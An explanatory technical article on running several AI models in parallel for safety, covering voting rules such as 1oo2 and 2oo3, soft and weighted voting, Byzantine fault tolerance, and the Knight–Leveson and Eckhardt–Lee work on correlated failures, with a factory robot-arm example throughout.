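# Running AI algorithms in parallel for safety: voting, disagreement, a channel offline, and when to stop

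## Why run more than one algorithm on the same task?

In engineering, redundancy means having more of something than a task needs, so that the task can continue if a part fails. With algorithms, this usually means running two or more programs or trained models on the same task at the same time and comparing or combining their outputs. This is meant to reveal an error in one of them before it does any harm, but whether it does depends mostly on the kind of error.

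Suppose a robot arm moves boxes inside a marked danger zone on a factory floor. Two cameras hang above the zone. Each has its own computer and its own image model, a neural network that detects whether a person is in the picture. Several times a second, each model outputs either "person" or "clear", and a "person" output can stop the arm.

Each complete path from camera to output is a *channel* and could do the job alone. The *voter* combines the channels' outputs into the single signal the arm acts on. It is called a voter even when there are only two channels and no vote takes place. The stopped arm is the *safe state*, a condition the machine can enter and hold without causing the harm in question. A *trip* is a command that puts the arm in that state, and a *spurious trip* is one triggered by something harmless, such as a shadow or a coat on a chair. Spurious trips injure nobody, but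 they reduce production and give operators who deal with them daily a reason to switch the system off.

The arm can be *fail-safe* because it stops after a fault, and a stopped arm is harmless. An aircraft cannot safely stop in mid-flight, so its essential controls must be *fail-operational*, meaning they keep working after a fault. Functions with a human fallback fall between the two. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control*, which describes an early fault-tolerant flight computer called SIFT, begins by noting that on the jets of its day the crew could always take over a failed computer's function or do without it. The crew has neither option if the aircraft cannot fly without the computer.

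Three everyday words also have fixed meanings here, and the usual reference for them is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of the error. In the factory, a defective memory cell is a fault, the wrong number in it is an error, and an arm that keeps swinging with someone in the zone is a failure. Many errors never lead to a failure, and redundancy is a way to keep more of them from leading to one.

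### Faults that copies catch and faults that copies repeat

The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on health and safety at work, divides control system failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures come from physical faults, such as wear, and occur at unpredictable times. Systematic faults are mistakes in specification or design that make the system fail whenever the circumstances that expose them arise. IEC 61508, the international standard on the functional safety of electronic systems, uses the same division. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification*, the standard counts software faults as systematic. It also sorts failures by effect (safe or dangerous) and by whether online diagnostics reveal them. If a camera cable breaks and leaves its channel stuck on "person", the failure is safe because the arm stops. A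 channel frozen on "clear" is a dangerous failure, and if no diagnostic detects it, it can last until the next test.

A neural network's mistakes are systematic faults, because nothing has broken. Suppose a network outputs "clear" for a picture of someone crouching in dark overalls because its training pictures contained hardly anyone like that. It will output "clear" every time it is given that picture.

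Suppose the factory saves money by installing two copies of one network behind one camera. Both copies have the same weights (the numbers set during training) and do the same arithmetic on the same pixels. Comparing their outputs will often expose a memory fault that corrupts the arithmetic in one copy. But if the network misses a worker crouching in dark overalls, both copies output "clear" and the arm keeps moving. Adding more copies would not help, because they would make the same mistake. Rounding differences between two chips might occasionally make the copies disagree on a borderline picture, but a safety case should not rely on this.

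Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, starts from the premise that running copies of the same model cannot make its output more reliable, because the same input produces the same error. Kharchenko and Odarushchenko (2024), in *Trustworthy AI Systems from Untrustworthy Components*, add that repeating the calculation on the same machine is no better. A design fault is present in every copy and every repeated run.

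Some published advice ignores the distinction. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends running identical AI components and accepting results only when they agree, as a way to tolerate components whose decisions are highly uncertain. One of its examples is the pair of AI chips in each Tesla computer, which must agree. Their agreement is a good check on the chips. But if both chips run the same network on the same camera images, it gives no information about whether the network has interpreted the scene correctly, which is the uncertainty the pattern is supposed to address. Machida is right on this point, and the pattern's claim is too strong.

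The condition "on the same input" matters, however. Ammann and Knight (1986), in *Data Diversity*, proposed running one program on several related or logically equivalent versions of its input and then voting on the results, because a program that fails at one point may work at a neighbouring one. Machida carries the idea over to trained models: a network that misses a person from one camera angle may find the same person from another. He writes β for the probability that the model errs on the second picture, given that it erred on the first. If the model errs on a share f of pictures, both outputs are wrong with probability

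β × f.

In his numerical example, f is 0.2 and β is 0.4, which gives 0.08. Fully independent errors would give 0.04, and a second picture with the same weakness (β = 1) would leave the original 0.2. These figures are illustrative, not measured on a real network, but they show why a second camera can help even with the same model.

The other remedy is to use different models. *Identical redundancy* repeats one design, while *diverse redundancy* uses different designs in the hope that they do not share the same faults. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) lists some ways to make channels differ: different architectures (such as a decision tree beside a neural network), different subsets of the training data, or just a different random starting point for training. How much each of these reduces shared faults has to be tested, but a new random seed is clearly a weaker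 measure than a new kind of sensor. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause disables several channels together. The cause can be a gap in shared training data, a power cut or, in the one-camera version of the factory, a dirty lens.

*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) lists transient hardware faults, unfamiliar inputs, shifts in the data and deliberate attacks among the threats to a driving model. Identical copies on separate computers protect against hardware faults, but protecting against the other threats requires channels that differ from each other.

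### Comparison, standby and supervision

So far both models have run all the time, and a voter has compared their outputs. This method, called *comparison*, doesn't require knowing in advance what a wrong output looks like, because any difference between the outputs signals a possible error. It takes twice the computing of a single model, and it can't detect errors that the models share.

In a *standby* arrangement, one algorithm does the work while the other waits. Typically the active computer sends a regular message to show that it is running, and if the messages stop, the spare takes over after a short delay. This handles a crash well, but it doesn't help when a model is running normally and outputs "clear" with a person in the zone, because that model still sends its messages on time. Standby is therefore mainly a way to keep a service going, and its value depends on how well the system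 detects that the active channel has failed. If the factory's active model crashes, the arm also needs a rule for the moments before the spare is ready, and the cautious rule is to stop.

*Supervision* gives the second algorithm the job of checking the first one's work. A supervisor for the danger zone might test whether the picture is sharp and bright enough to use, or raise an alarm if the model detects a person in the middle of the zone in one frame but not in the next, since nobody could leave that quickly. Checks like these can be much simpler than the model they check, which makes them easier to test thoroughly. But a supervisor catches only the errors its rules cover. If the model never detects the crouching worker, the rule about disappearing people won't raise an alarm. By the definition above, such a supervisor is not a channel, because it could not guard the zone alone.

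Real designs mix these arrangements. For example, the recovery block, an old scheme in software engineering, combines standby with a supervisor that controls the handover. The scheme runs a primary program, applies an acceptance test to its result, and switches to an alternate program if the result fails.

### Safety and availability are different goals

Avižienis and colleagues define *safety* as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and *availability* as readiness for correct service. An unplugged robot arm, for example, is safe but unavailable.

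A second channel can reduce missed detections or false stops, but these goals conflict, and the voting rule determines which one the channel serves. If the arm stops when either model outputs "person", a worker is in danger only if both models miss, but every false alarm from either model halts production. If the arm stops only when both models output "person", most false alarms no longer halt production, but a single miss is enough to leave the arm moving. The equipment is the same in both cases, so the difference in error rates comes from the voting rule.

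Two channels cannot settle a disagreement. If one model outputs "person" and the other "clear", one of them is wrong, but the outputs don't show which. Sailors had a saying about this, "Never go to sea with two chronometers; take one or three." A second chronometer does at least reveal an error, but a ship in mid-ocean still has to choose a course. Detecting an error is especially useful for a machine with a safe state, because a factory can stop the arm without first finding out which model was right.

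A common simplification, used in Machida's analysis of two-version systems, is to count the system as failed only when both models are wrong, as if the correct output always prevailed. That is accurate for missed people in the danger zone when either model can stop the arm, but not for false alarms, where the wrong output prevails. For a task such as reading a speed limit, where neither answer is safe by default, someone still has to specify how the system picks the correct one.

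With three channels, two can outvote the third. If two models output "clear" and the third outputs "person", a majority voter takes "clear", and the arm keeps moving despite what was probably a false alarm. The voter can also identify the channel that disagreed and report it for repair. If the system then drops that channel and continues with two, it is in a *degraded mode*, operation with less than the full design provides. As with two chronometers, a disagreement between the remaining channels doesn't show which one is wrong.

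Majority voting can still fail if two of the three models share a blind spot, such as for dark overalls, and the third does not. If either of two channels could stop the arm, a pair containing the good model would have saved the worker. Under majority voting, the two bad models outvote it. Adding a third channel with a majority vote mostly improves availability, at the expense of some of the safety that the cautious two-channel rule provides.

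### From unreliable relays to neural networks

The theory goes back to five lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952. The published notes, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), treat error as an essential part of a machine's workings that the design must account for. His basic step is to feed the same information into several identical machines and take the majority result as true. If three machines each err one time in ten, independently, the majority is wrong less than three times in a hundred.

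The improvement depends on his explicit assumption that errors on the incoming lines are independent. The voter can also fail, and the output can be no more reliable than the last component that handles it. If the voter errs more than about one time in six, repeated voting makes the output less reliable, until it is no better than a coin toss. Building a full system this way also roughly triples the number of parts for every step added to the longest chain of operations, which he judged impractical. He proposed instead to carry each message on a large bundle of lines and to read it as "yes" or "no" only when a large enough share of the lines agreed. Anything in between counted as undecided, which makes this an early example of voting with an option to abstain.

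Running identical machines in parallel helps when parts break at random, but not when the design is faulty, because every copy has the same fault. According to Kharchenko and Odarushchenko, von Neumann had mainly hardware in mind, but in the following decades hardware's share of computer failures shrank while that of software design faults grew. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without contact with one another, all the versions run in parallel, and a vote determines the output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which revisits the method with AI programmers, restates the argument for it. If the versions fail independently, and each fails rarely, the probability of a wrong majority falls exponentially as versions are added. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the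 independence assumption in 1986 and found that it did not hold. Because every team works from the same specification, an ambiguity or omission in it can also mislead them all.

Machida applied the scheme to trained models and called it *N-version machine learning*. The training data largely replaces the specification, so models trained on the same pictures share a source, much as the programming teams shared a specification. Later work applies the scheme to particular tasks and refines the voting rules. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), for example, replaces the plain majority with votes weighted by each model's confidence and reliability.

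*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives a way to measure the upper limit on any voting rule's performance before choosing a rule. The measure is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right. In the paper's example, two detectors process a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. The limit is two thirds, because a voting rule might accept the one detection of the bicycle, but no rule can find a dog that both detectors missed.

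## How does a voter turn several outputs into one decision?

A voter follows a fixed rule that gives one output for every combination of channel outputs. For a yes-or-no safety action such as stopping the factory arm, engineers write the rule as *M-out-of-N*, or MooN, which means the arm stops when at least M of the N channels output "person". The cautious two-channel rule, 1oo2, stops the arm when either model outputs "person", 2oo2 requires both models, and 2oo3 requires a majority of three.

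How many failures a system can survive depends on the voting rule as well as the number of channels. Risknowlogy's *Redundancy, HFT, and Voting in Safety Systems*, a consultancy's guide, illustrates this with two valves in a pipe. If the safety function is to stop the flow, only one valve has to close (1oo2), so the function still works when the other sticks open. If the function is to start the flow, both valves must open (2oo2), and one stuck valve defeats it. In general, a MooN system needs M of its N channels to work, so it can tolerate N − M dangerous failures: one under 1oo2 or 2oo3, two under 2oo4, and none under 2oo2.

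### Missed trips and spurious trips

Suppose each channel misses a person in the zone with probability p and outputs "person" for an empty zone with probability q, and suppose the channels err independently. A MooN voter misses the person when fewer than M channels output "person", so at least N − M + 1 channels must miss. It trips spuriously when at least M channels raise a false alarm on the same picture. Both cases use the same formula, with e standing for p or q and C(N, i) for the number of ways to pick i channels out of N:

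P(at least k of N channels err) = Σ C(N, i) × eⁱ × (1 − e)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to N.

Under 1oo2, the voter misses only if both channels miss, which has probability p². It stops the arm spuriously if either channel gives a false alarm, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². Under 2oo2 the formulas swap, so the miss rate is 2p − p² and the spurious rate is q². Under 2oo3, the voter is wrong when at least two channels make the same kind of error. There are three ways for exactly two channels to miss and one way for all three to miss, so the miss rate is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. The spurious rate is the same expression with q in place of p.

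With a miss rate of 0.01 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 per channel, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Missed trips | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1oo2 | 0.0001 | 0.0396 |
| 2oo2 | 0.0199 | 0.0004 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 2oo4 | 0.000004 | 0.0023 |

In 10,000 pictures with a worker in the zone, one channel would miss 100, 1oo2 would miss 1, 2oo3 would miss 3 and 2oo2 would miss 199. In 10,000 pictures of an empty zone, one channel would raise 200 false alarms, 1oo2 would raise 396, 2oo3 would raise 12 and 2oo2 would raise 4.

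With two channels, either voting rule makes one kind of error much rarer and roughly doubles the other. Two-out-of-three voting (2oo3) makes both misses and spurious trips rarer than a single channel does, which is the main reason to add a third channel. It has three times as many misses as one-out-of-two voting (1oo2) and about 3% as many spurious trips.

Those spurious trips matter more the more often the system decides. At three pictures a second, it processes 10,000 pictures in under an hour. Nearly 400 of them would trigger a false stop under 1oo2, though many would probably come in a row. No factory would accept that, so the designer would have to use 2oo3, build better channels, or require a detection in several successive pictures, which delays the stop.

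Shared blind spots would bring the miss rates of 1oo2, 2oo3 and 2oo4 much closer to the 0.01 of a single channel.

### Labels and confidence scores

A model that reads traffic signs chooses among dozens of labels. A *majority* voter outputs a label if more than half the models chose it, and a *unanimous* voter only if all of them did. If three models read a sign as 60, 80 and 120, neither voter outputs a label. This can also happen with two models. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) combined two different neural networks with a 2oo2 vote and reported a rate of "undecided" outputs alongside true and false positives.

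Having many labels helps majority voting in one way, because two wrong models outvote a correct third only if they choose the same wrong label. If the only labels are "person" and "clear", two wrong models always agree.

Majority voting ignores each model's confidence. *Soft voting* uses it by adding up the probabilities the models give each label and picking the label with the highest total. Suppose three models are classifying a speed-limit sign. Two give "60" a probability of 0.55 and "120" a probability of 0.45, while the third gives "60" 0.02 and "120" 0.98. The majority label is "60", but soft voting picks "120" because the totals are 1.12 for "60" and 1.88 for "120". This is an improvement if the third model had a clear view of the sign and the other two did not, but if the third model is confidently wrong, its output overrides two correct ones.

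A majority voter is safer against one confidently wrong model, since that model has only one vote. Requiring unanimity is safer still, because one correct model can block a wrong label, though the system then has no label. If all the models make the same confident mistake, none of these rules catches it. Neural networks' probabilities are also often poorly *calibrated*, meaning that a model may be right much less than 98% of the time when it gives a label a probability of 0.98.

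*Weighted voting* multiplies each model's vote by a fixed weight, usually higher for models with a better record. *Weighted soft voting* applies the weights to the models' probabilities instead. Weights limit the damage from a weak model but increase the damage when the most trusted model is wrong. In a vote on labels, a model with more than half the total weight always decides the result by itself.

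### Weighted voting on traffic signs under attack

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* compared these rules using three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, all trained on the same German traffic-sign pictures. It used half of the 12,630 test pictures to set the weights and the other half to measure the results.

The weights reflect how dangerous each model's mistakes are. Confusing one pedestrian warning sign with another counts 0, a minor error counts 1, and a severe one, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, counts 10. A model's risk score is its average count per picture, and its weight is inversely proportional to that score. This gave EfficientNetB0 a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126.

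In the first test, weighted soft voting was right on 98.40% of pictures and made 11 severe errors. EfficientNetB0 alone was right on 98.13% and made 17. On a fresh split of the pictures, the vote made 14 severe errors and EfficientNetB0 made 16. Such small numbers are weak evidence that the vote is safer than its best member on ordinary pictures.

The study then altered the pictures to cause mistakes. The *fast gradient sign method* changes the pixels in one small step in the direction that most increases a model's error, and *projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps, in this case ten. The one-step attack did little harm, costing EfficientNetB0 0.84 percentage points of accuracy and weighted soft voting 0.21. PGD, held to the same maximum change per pixel, was far more damaging:

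| Model or voting rule | Accuracy, clean | Severe errors, clean | Accuracy, PGD | Severe errors, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 33 | 46.90% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 20 | 56.77% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 16 | 55.47% | 118 |
| Majority | 97.89% | 16 | 61.74% | 338 |
| Weighted | 98.16% | 16 | 60.74% | 62 |
| Soft | 98.34% | 15 | 61.85% | 66 |
| Weighted soft | 98.35% | 14 | 62.20% | 48 |

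The voting rules hardly differ in accuracy under attack, but majority voting makes seven times as many severe errors as weighted soft voting. This is probably partly because the majority voter used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest of the three models, when all three disagreed. A rule that fell back on the best model, or gave no answer, might have done much better.

The study's claim of greater robustness rests mainly on a comparison with AlexNet, which any sensible combination should beat. Comparing the votes with EfficientNetB0 is harder because the paper does not state which model the attacks targeted, so the single models and the votes may have faced different attacks. If EfficientNetB0 holds more than half the weight, weighted voting should match it whenever both receive the same pictures. Their results are identical on clean pictures but differ under PGD, with 62 severe errors against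 118.

If so, the weighted row is the better stand-in for EfficientNetB0, and weighted soft voting made 14 fewer severe errors than the best model in 6,315 pictures. It still misread more than a third of the signs. On a second set of signs, ArTS, weighted soft voting made 15 severe errors under PGD, compared with 49 for weighted voting and 43 for majority voting. It was therefore the best of the tested rules against PGD, but none of them makes these three models safe under a strong attack.

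### Numbers and boxes

Channels that output a number rarely agree exactly. Suppose three sensors measure a worker's distance from the arm as 4.1, 4.2 and 9.8 metres. The average is 6.0 metres, which matches none of the readings, and the *median*, or middle value, is 4.2. With three channels, one wrong value can never move the median outside the range of the two good ones, but two values wrong in the same direction can move it anywhere. The arm's designer might prefer to use the smallest distance instead. This is equivalent to 1oo2 or 1oo3 voting, because the arm stops whenever any channel measures the worker as too close.

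To detect disagreement between numbers, a voter needs a *tolerance band*, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. If the band is too narrow, ordinary measurement noise looks like a fault, and if it is too wide, a channel can drift a long way before the voter flags it. The voter also needs a rule for when one output agrees with two others that disagree with each other. With a band of 0.3 metres, for example, 4.25 agrees with both 4.0 and 4.5, but 4.0 does not agree with 4.5.

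Object detectors output a list of labelled boxes, so a voter must first match the boxes that refer to the same object. Overlap is usually measured by *intersection over union*, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In Nagao and Machida's experiments, boxes with the same label and an overlap of at least 0.5 counted as one object. The voter then kept the object if any detector had found it (the affirmative rule), if at least half had (consensus), or if all had (unanimous). This is MooN voting applied to each object separately, but the matching step can also fail. If two detectors find the same worker but their boxes overlap by only 0.45, the voter counts two objects with one vote each, and the unanimous rule discards both.

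Nagao and Machida tested the voting rules on 2,000 pictures per camera from Carla, a driving simulator. They started with one detector, YOLOv8n, and added four others of different designs one at a time. The coverage measure, their upper limit on what a vote could achieve, rose from 0.806 to 0.956. Their lower limit, the share of cases in which every detector is right, fell from 0.806 to 0.628. A voting rule's result lies between these two limits.

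The actual gain was much smaller. The measure was mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1, rising when a detector finds objects and falling when it reports false ones. The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588. The best vote, four detectors under the consensus rule, scored 0.609, and adding a fifth detector lowered the score to 0.559. One likely reason is that "at least half" means 2oo4 with four detectors but 3oo5 with five, so adding the fifth also made the rule stricter.

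The upper limit is also out of reach for any voter that only counts votes. Reaching it would require the voter to reject a false detection made by only one detector, which the others rightly left out, but keep a correct detection made by only one detector. Both get one vote out of five, so the voter needs other information to tell them apart, such as which detector is usually right about that kind of object.

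The gap is even clearer with extra cameras, which help only if the voter can match their boxes to those from the first camera. With one detector and five cameras, the upper limit rose from 0.806 to 0.903, but mAP under the affirmative rule fell from 0.522 to 0.387. The study scored every camera against the objects visible in the centre view, and the outermost cameras reached only 0.206 and 0.243 on their own.

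Across all 35 possible groups of three from seven detectors, a higher upper limit correlated with a higher mAP, more strongly under the affirmative rule (0.72) than under the unanimous rule (0.41). Nagao and Machida therefore suggest the affirmative or consensus rule for detectors that complement each other. They also advise choosing a third detector that is seldom right on the same objects as the first two. This advice needs care because a detector can meet the condition simply by being bad. The pair with the highest upper limit included SSD, the weakest detector when tested alone, and under the affirmative rule the pair scored 0.551, less than its other member, FCOS, scored alone (0.570). All of these results come from one simulated town, and mAP does not separately measure how many people the detectors missed, which a safety designer would want to know first.

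### The voter can fail too

A shared voter is a single point of failure. Von Neumann warned about unreliable voters, and a small example shows how much they matter. Suppose each of three channels gives the right output 99% of the time. A perfect majority voter would raise that to 99.97%. If the voter fails once in 100 decisions, the system is right only 98.97% of the time, slightly worse than one channel with no voter. To keep most of the benefit, the voter has to fail much less often than 3 times in 10,000.

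This is realistic for a yes-or-no vote, because a majority circuit needs only a few logic gates and engineers can test every combination of inputs. Some systems also use three copies of the voter. The 1oo2 rule may not need a central voter. If each channel controls its own switch in the arm's power line, either switch can cut the power, much as either of Risknowlogy's valves can stop the flow.

Voters for software and AI models are more complicated. According to *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016), the component that runs N-version programs must handle the vote, give every version consistent input, pass messages between versions, synchronise them and enforce deadlines. A voter for object detectors must also match boxes across detectors, and a soft voter depends on the quality of the probabilities it receives. Each addition may improve the average result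 but makes the voter harder to test, which is a reason to base the final stop command on a simpler rule.

### When three channels are not enough

So far each channel has given one output to one voter. In some systems several computers each do their own voting, and a faulty component may send them different values. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some are traitors. Engineers now call a fault *Byzantine* if the component may behave in any way, including giving conflicting information to different parts of the system.

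Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three participants cannot handle one traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who tell each other what they heard. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports hearing "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander and attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders, the lieutenants must still take the same action. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell who the traitor is. With a third lieutenant, each can follow the majority of the orders that all three report, and one traitor can no longer make the loyal lieutenants act differently.

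Agreement despite f Byzantine faults generally takes at least 3f + 1 participants, so tolerating one fault takes four. A counting argument used for many modern protocols gives the same number. Since f of the N participants may never respond, the system must be able to decide after hearing from N − f of them. Any two groups of that size share at least N − 2f members. At least one shared member must be non-faulty to prevent contradictory decisions, so N − 2f must be greater than f, and N must be at least 3f + 1. The limit in Lamport and colleagues' problem applies to unsigned messages. With signatures that nobody can forge, a faulty participant cannot misreport what someone else sent, and agreement in that problem is possible with fewer participants.

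Byzantine faults can occur without malice. In NASA slides on flight computers, Andrew Loveless describes a faulty device that puts a marginal signal on a shared wire, which some computers read as one value and others as another. NASA's *Test Stories* reports that the Space Shuttle's systems failed to agree several times because they handled Byzantine faults incorrectly. Loveless notes that tolerating one such fault takes four isolated units, but some of these can be simple message relays rather than full processors.

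None of this is necessary when every channel reports once to a single trusted voter. In that case 2f + 1 channels are enough, even if the f faulty ones are malicious, because each can cast only one wrong vote. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for more reliable language-model systems, uses this smaller number on the grounds that model errors resemble crashes. The number is right if the vote counter is trustworthy and at most f models are wrong at once, but the comparison is poor, because a mistaken model gives a wrong answer rather than no answer.

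### Does Byzantine fault tolerance make AI safer?

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* proposes running at least 3f + 1 AI modules to tolerate f faulty ones, preferably using different designs, and acting only on outputs that enough modules accept. It recommends an established protocol in which one module proposes an output, the others confirm to each other that they received the same proposal, and all commit to it once enough confirmations arrive. If the proposing module fails, another takes over. The paper has no experiments, so its argument relies on the analogy with distributed computers.

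The analogy holds for faults in communication. If several computers control one vehicle and one of them sends conflicting commands, the protocol keeps the healthy computers in agreement, but it does not ensure that their shared decision is correct. The guarantee applies only when at most f modules are faulty, and the protocol does not prevent a gap in the training data from making more than f modules wrong at once. The paper acknowledges this limit and warns that modules with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision.

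The paper's self-driving car example does not need the protocol. Its five modules report to a central controller, which is the single-voter case, so three modules would be enough to tolerate one fault. Four modules classify an object as a plastic bag, one classifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. The paper presents this as the majority correcting a mistake, but if the fifth module is the only one with a working radar, the car hits a pedestrian under the same rule. Requiring wide agreement is cautious for a risky action such as accelerating, but it is dangerous for braking, so a safer design would brake unless enough modules agree that the road is clear.

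The paper is also imprecise about how many modules must agree. For five modules and one possible fault, it would allow a command after "at least 3 (or 4)" approvals. Two groups of three may share only one member, which could be the faulty one, so only the threshold of four is safe by the paper's own argument.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 language models to settle on one number from among their starting values. The models had no stake in which number won. Even with no faulty agent, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and most failures were runs that reached the time limit. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Both are small by current standards, so stronger models may do much better. The result is a reason not to let models negotiate agreement in conversation,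 but it is only weak evidence against the 2025 proposal, which can run its protocol in ordinary code.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report a far more favourable result. Their groups of seven language models reached correct answers with six "Byzantine" members, well past the one-third limit. Their method gives more influence to answers with higher confidence, which they either ask the model for or estimate from its internal activity. The experiment does not overturn the limit, because the six faulty members were weaker models answering in good faith, which are much easier to outweigh than models that behave arbitrarily. Each task also had only ten questions, chosen because strong models got them right and weak ones did not. When the models stated their own confidence, the fully connected group was right on 90% of the mathematics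 questions but only 30% of the safety questions.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that Zheng and colleagues' method assumes faulty agents report their confidence honestly. In the paper's alternative, the receiving agents judge each answer, so a malicious agent cannot raise its own weight by claiming to be certain.

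## How much does another channel help if the channels make the same mistakes?

The error rates above for 1oo2 and 2oo3 voting apply when channels err independently. Real channels usually share some errors, so an extra channel helps less than those rates suggest. Much of the theory about the size of this shortfall comes from 1980s research on programs written by hand.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

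Early trials of N-version programming did not test the independence assumption properly. In two of them, the experimenters counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, which hides any error the versions share.

Knight and Leveson ran a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the 241 values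 each program produced for each input with those from a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same rates. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On each of two inputs, eight programs failed.

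In some pairs, one version failed on every input that made the other fail. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those inputs. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about once in three million tests.

Some shared mistakes were easy to make. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. One program with this fault failed 231 times. Another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results in limited-precision arithmetic. This fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson later found that many joint failures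 came from faults that looked unrelated but happened to affect the same inputs. The number of shared faults is therefore a poor measure of how often programs fail together.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, which used a stricter process and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

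Knight and Leveson replied that the Los Angeles group had published counts of faults, not of joint failures, and so had not tested independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test it, on 20 programs developed by a method close to the one used in Los Angeles, and also rejected independence. As for quality, Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed on average on 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than any published for a Los Angeles experiment.

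Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised a stronger objection. He argued that a voter produces a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. If three programs give three different answers, there is no majority, so the voter can detect the problem. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no output when it needs one has also failed. Joseph's objection holds for fail-safe systems, but not for fail-operational ones, which must keep producing output. It also doesn't apply to yes-or-no outputs, because two wrong answers always match.

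The reply is one side's account of the argument, but none of the criticisms it quotes presents a statistical test in which independence held, so Knight and Leveson have the better case on that narrow question. Their data also show that extra versions help, and they did not claim otherwise. Groups of three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, roughly 17 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed more than 600 times less often than single programs.

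The results also varied a lot around the average. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some of the 2oo3 systems that could be built from the 27 programs were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

### Why separately built channels fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had already offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They considered every program that programmers might write for a task. Some inputs make hardly any of these programs fail, and others make many fail. The *difficulty* of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of the programs that fail on it. They treated building a version as drawing one program at random, and building two versions independently as making two separate draws.

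On a given input x, the two programs both fail with probability θ(x)², exactly as independence requires. But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, so the failure rates in use are averages over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. With E for such an average and Var for the variance,

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var[θ].

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only E[θ]². The actual probability is higher by the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too, even if the two teams never communicate.

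We can treat the factory's image models the same way. Suppose that one picture in eight shows a worker crouching in poor light, and that 40% of the models the factory might train would miss such a worker. Suppose also that no model misses anyone in the other pictures. A single model misses the worker in 0.125 × 0.4 = 5% of pictures. Two separately trained models both miss the worker in 0.125 × 0.4² = 2% of pictures, eight times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent.

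Adding versions reduces failures less when the versions make the same mistakes than when they fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for a hypothetical case in which about 1% of inputs caused any failures and no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote of five versions reduced the failure rate about 100-fold, but would have reduced it more than 100,000-fold if the versions had failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

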